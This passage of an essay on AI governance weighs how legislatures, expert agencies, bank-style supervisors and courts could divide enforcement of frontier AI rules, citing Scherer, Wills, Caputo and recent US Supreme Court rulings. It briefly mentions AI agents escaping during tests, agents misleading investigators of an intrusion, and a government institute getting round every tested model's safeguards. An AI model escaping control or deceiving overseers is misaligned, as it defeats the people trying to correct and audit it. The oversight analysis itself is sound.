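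Courts are good at finding out what happened in one case but much worse at finding out what usually happens. Suppose a hospital sues a developer whose model helped a hacker attack it. The jury will hear a lot about the safeguard that failed but little about the attacks the same model helped other hospitals prevent. Each side picks its own expert witnesses, and a company with enough money can find a qualified person to support almost any position. Lawyers choose cases partly for what they might win, so the cases that reach court may not involve the most dangerous systems.

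Scherer concluded that legislatures should set the goals of AI regulation, including how much risk to the public is acceptable. Agencies should work out what those goals require, and courts should decide who is responsible when an AI system has caused harm.

His own proposal used all three. Congress would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe, but developers could still sell systems without a certificate. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove that a company was negligent. With an uncertified system, the victim would not have to prove fault, and could recover the whole loss from any company that helped make, sell or operate it. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to seek certification, and the agency would not need the power to ban anything.

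This works less well for frontier AI, where a disaster could cost more than any company could pay. Scherer himself warned that acting after harm might not be enough if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. An agency that can only withhold a certificate could not stop a rich and confident developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### What does a norm turn on?

Enforcing a norm well requires relevant knowledge, but that knowledge isn't always technical. Whether a company met a duty to report an incident within 72 hours depends mostly on dates and on what its staff knew. A lawyer with access to the company's emails can enforce this duty better than a machine learning researcher without them.

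Technical questions call for more than one kind of expert. To find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a regulator needs people who know how to get the best performance out of a model, biologists who know which steps novices fail at, and perhaps intelligence officers who know what attackers have tried. The developer probably has the best experts of the first kind but not of the others. Scherer adds that experts on today's AI may struggle to judge the next generation, because the field has changed direction several times.

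Some questions have no technical answer. Suppose every expert agrees that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody kill 100,000 people, and that it will speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year. On average, ten people a year would be killed and 50 would be saved. One person would release the model because it saves 40 lives a year on balance. Another would refuse because the people who might die never agreed to the risk, and a disaster on that scale could do lasting damage to a whole country. More testing wouldn't settle their dispute, because they already agree about the facts.

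An expert can explain the consequences of each choice, but their opinion on that dispute deserves no more weight than anyone else's. Legislators sometimes hand such questions to an agency to get them "out of politics". Scherer quotes the law professor James Freedman's reply that this "does not change the nature of the issues to be decided". The agency's choice is still political, but voters find it harder to see who made it.

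### How Britain built its own experts

The second premise is true at any given moment, but governments can change which bodies have the knowledge. In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then it had hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of roughly £66 million a year, and access to public supercomputers.

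The institute has tested models from several leading developers, some of them before release. It also published its testing software so that others could run and check similar tests. In December 2025 it reported that its staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute, a government body, had therefore learned things that at least some of the developers would have wanted to know.

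Scherer worried that agencies could not match private salaries for experts in a new technology. The institute's experience suggests that this makes hiring harder but not impossible. Its job adverts have offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading developers pay senior researchers. Some people evidently accept less money for work they consider important, but it is less certain that enough of them will stay for ten years.

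The institute, however, has no legal powers over developers, so it can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. In April 2024, five months after leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain to government testing, Politico reported that most of them had not given the institute access to models before release. Access improved later that year, but the companies could withdraw it. California's attorney general, by contrast, can take a developer to court but is still recruiting technical staff.

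A legislature that always gave each task to the most expert body at the time would also make the current distribution of expertise permanent. People learn to evaluate models by evaluating them, so a government that leaves the work to developers because its own staff lack experience will still lack experienced staff five years later.

### Experts who do not act

Before Boeing's 737 MAX entered service, the US aviation regulator authorised some Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft well. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later found that some of the authorised employees had known of safety concerns but not passed them on to the regulator.

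Expertise also does little good if a regulator hesitates to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 warnings outstanding against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had found many of the problems, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not been forceful enough in making the bank fix them.

A less expert body can stop more dangerous models than a more expert one if it acts on more of its findings. Suppose a developer's safety team recognises 90 out of 100 dangerous models, but its managers are under commercial pressure and hold back only half of those, so the developer stops 45. A regulator that recognises only 70 but acts on 90% of its findings stops 63. At that rate, the regulator does better than the developer as long as it recognises more than half of the dangerous models.

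The calculation leaves out safe models that the regulator would block by mistake, and a less skilled regulator would probably block more of them. Still, extra knowledge does little good if the people who have it don't use it, which is the main reason to reject the third premise. But independence doesn't always matter more than expertise. A regulator that recognised only 20 of the 100 dangerous models could stop at most 20, however independent it was.

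### Supervising the company

If much of the knowledge is inside the companies, a government can send its own people in to get it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision, a method that grew out of bank oversight. Supervisors have wide powers to gather information and discretion about what to do with it. They can read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees at every level, without first having to suspect the company of an offence.

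The law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors might mainly read regular reports and tell each developer about good safety practices they had seen elsewhere. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

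A system like this could cover models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. A supervisor with access to OpenAI's staff in May 2026 might have heard that agents were escaping and asked why the tests were continuing. But the supervisor might have spoken to the wrong people. Even OpenAI's managers didn't connect the failure of its software store with the agents' message board.

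Supervision also fits the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A supervisor assigned to one company can learn how it makes decisions and apply that knowledge to its next model. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank groups. There are only a few frontier developers, so a government could afford teams of a similar size.

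The United States already has expert supervisors who deal with frontier AI, but they supervise the businesses that use it. Roland (2026) reports that in May 2026 banking regulators were considering how to supervise banks' use of Anthropic's Mythos model. They could tell a bank to take precautions with Mythos, but that would give them no say in how Anthropic trains it.

Wills accepts that supervision has serious drawbacks. Supervisors may become too deferential to companies, especially those that could later hire them at much higher salaries. They may treat similar firms differently or gradually extend their work to minor risks, and hackers may try to steal the secrets they collect. He thinks careful design and hiring can keep these problems under control. US nuclear regulators, for example, normally move the inspectors who work at a power plant after at most seven years, so that they don't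 start acting like its staff. The drawback of rotation is that the new inspector knows less about the plant.

In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision is justified only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions.

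These conditions are easier to apply to one norm at a time than to the whole industry. A deadline for reporting incidents doesn't need supervision. The adequacy of safeguards on a new model is much better suited to supervision, because nobody can yet write a good rule for it and the evidence is inside the company. The condition that supervision could work is the hardest to verify in advance. Wills points to the long use of supervision in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but officials who supervise AI developers would have far fewer accepted ways to measure the risks.

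### The capability-accountability trap

The more supervisors know, the harder it is for others to check their work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government that wants to control a complex technology has to become more sophisticated, but then courts, legislators and the public can no longer easily tell whether it is acting in their interest. If they simplify the government enough to follow what it does, it may lose control of the technology.

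Caputo traces this problem to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways because judges and legislators couldn't keep up with them. Since then, overseers have mostly dealt with it by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. A judge who can't tell whether an agency's science is correct can at least check whether the agency considered the evidence and answered its critics.

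These procedures can make rules slow to revise. A recent change to the US limit on fine particles in the air altered a single number. It took three years, 700,000 public comments and an explanation about 200 pages long, although the law requires only a "concise" one. Few members of the public will read 200 pages, so the extra procedure may also have made the decision harder to follow. If an AI regulator took three years to revise a testing requirement, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

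For Caputo, accountability depends on whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who was responsible for it. An agency can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If a minister bans a model without explanation, everyone knows whom to blame but not whether the ban made sense. A committee of 12 experts that publishes a long technical analysis may have excellent reasons, but voters can't vote its members out.

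### Three limits in US law

Three recent US Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for Congress to leave decisions to expert agencies. Each moved some power to a body that usually knows less about the subject.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) was about who decides what a law means. Herring fishermen objected to paying for the observers on their boats, which a federal agency required but the statute didn't clearly authorise. Since *Chevron* (1984), judges had generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the deliberations on *Chevron*, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In *Loper Bright*, the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

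An agency keeps more freedom when it decides facts or makes choices that Congress has clearly left to it. If a statute forbade developers to "deploy" dangerous models, a judge would now decide whether using a model inside the company counts as deploying it. But if the statute told the agency to require "appropriate" safeguards, the agency could choose among them, and a judge would mainly check that it had stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. Such wording may not be enough for an agency's most important policy choices, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires Congress to authorise those clearly.

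In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager accused of fraud, had a right to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission had tried the case before its own judge and ordered him to pay $300,000. An American AI agency might therefore have to persuade jurors before it could fine a company for misleading the public about safety, while the European Commission can impose its fines itself. The right to a jury applied because the SEC wanted a financial penalty, so the ruling is much less of an obstacle to ordering a company to withdraw a model. The FRONTIER Act largely fits this distinction between fines and orders, since a court would impose its fines and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model.

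*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, was about whether a president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Congress had forbidden this, but President Trump removed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress restrict such removals. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding regulations, decides cases or sues companies.

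In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of law and practice, and asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, concerning the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case before dismissing her.

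The *Slaughter* ruling directly covers only the FTC, but a new AI agency would have trouble avoiding it. Licensing developers and restricting their models would almost certainly count as executive power, and the agency could hardly claim a history like the Federal Reserve's. Scherer's plan depended on an independent agency with its own board. He gave limits on dismissal as an example of how Congress could protect such an agency from politics, but those limits are probably no longer available. The ruling would affect the FRONTIER Act less, because the Act's officials would work in the Commerce Department, which the president already controls.

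According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other side. But a commission that can't act without agreement between the parties might be too slow to stop a dangerous model. A body that only tested models and published the results might also be easier to protect, since it wouldn't enforce anything against companies. This is uncertain because the Court didn't define the limits of executive power.

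Caputo thinks the Court has correctly identified the problem but chosen the wrong remedy. Its rulings clarify who is responsible for a decision, but they weaken expert government just as advanced AI and other new risks require more of it. He would use AI to help judges, legislators and the public examine agencies' work. Agencies that relied on AI would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. Courts would defer more readily to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

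Caputo's tools could make a 200-page explanation much easier to check, but the people checking it would then depend on AI. A judge might ask an AI system whether a regulator was right to trust a developer's safety case, and the best system for the job might come from the same developer. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion needed a model's help to read the logs, and found that it accepted the agents' claims too readily. The tools may work well for ordinary regulation before they are reliable enough to judge frontier models.

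### Dividing one norm among several bodies

Enforcing a single norm can require answering several different questions, though we have so far assumed that one body enforces each norm from beginning to end. To enforce the norm "do not deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable", for example, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, what the model can do, and whether the company broke its duty.

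How much risk to accept is a choice about values, so elected politicians should make it, or at least approve it. In practice, experts often propose the numbers. After a public inquiry into a nuclear power station at Sizewell, Britain's health and safety regulator published its view of tolerable risk in 1988. It later suggested that no activity should normally expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Parliament didn't write that figure, but the regulator published it, and politicians could have rejected it.

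A legislature could use the same method for AI by asking a regulator to propose a limit and then voting on it. A limit on each person's risk would not be enough, since a very unlikely disaster could kill millions while adding little to any one person's annual risk. Legislators would also need to say how much worse they consider one disaster that kills 100,000 people than 100,000 accidents that each kill one person.

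A technical body should assess what the model can do and estimate how well its safeguards work, because the risk depends on both. It should have full access to the model and to the developer's own results. The developer should supply evidence, but the technical body should make the final judgment. This body could be a team of supervisors or a testing institute like Britain's, if the institute had the power to demand access.

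Courts are well suited to deciding whether a company broke its duty, because the answer depends on what particular people knew and did. Judges and juries can decide whether a company released a model before finishing its tests, or hid a bad result. They don't have to determine the right level of risk for society or predict how rival companies would respond to a delay, which are polycentric problems that courts handle badly.

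However, a court will usually rule too late to prevent harm. Somebody must be able to stop a release within days, on incomplete evidence. That should be a regulator or minister who applies the legislature's limit to the technical body's findings. A court should be able to review the decision soon afterwards.

When the work is divided this way, the answers can conflict. Suppose the legislature limits the chance of a major disaster to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the testing institute estimates that a model's risk is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. Because the limit lies inside that range, the model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it is safe enough, but can be released if the regulator has to prove it is too dangerous. The legislature should therefore decide who has the burden of proof, because with evidence this uncertain, that choice may matter more than the limit.

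The institute and the court may also seem to disagree when they don't. Imagine two companies that release equally dangerous models. The first tested its model thoroughly but missed the danger, as did the institute. The second found the danger and hid it. Both models should come off the market, but the case for punishing the second company is much stronger. If the law allows a withdrawal only after a court finds fault, the first company's model stays in use. It would be better to let the regulator order a withdrawal whenever the risk exceeds the limit, and to require proof of fault only for a penalty.

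The institute and the courts would conflict if the institute approved a model, the model then helped someone attack a hospital, and a jury found that the developer had been careless. Treating the approval as a complete defence would leave the hospital without compensation for the institute's mistake. Ignoring the approval would give developers less reason to cooperate with the institute. Scherer proposes a compromise in which certification makes a developer harder to sue but not immune. His proposed agency would also have to publish a report whenever somebody won a negligence case over the design of a certified system, as investigators do after an air accident. The jury's verdict would then help the experts improve their tests.

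Finally, a president or minister may want to release a model that the institute considers too dangerous, perhaps because a rival country is about to release its own. Since *Slaughter*, a US president could probably dismiss the head of a regulator who refused to allow the release. Elected leaders have a reasonable claim to decide how much risk to accept, but they shouldn't be able to change the estimate of the risk.

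In Britain, if a department's most senior civil servant thinks a spending plan is poor value, the minister can proceed only by giving a written instruction, which the government normally publishes. An AI law could similarly require the institute to publish its estimate, without details that would help attackers, before any politician overrules it. The politician would then have to say openly that the benefits justify the risk, and could not claim that the experts had found the model safe.
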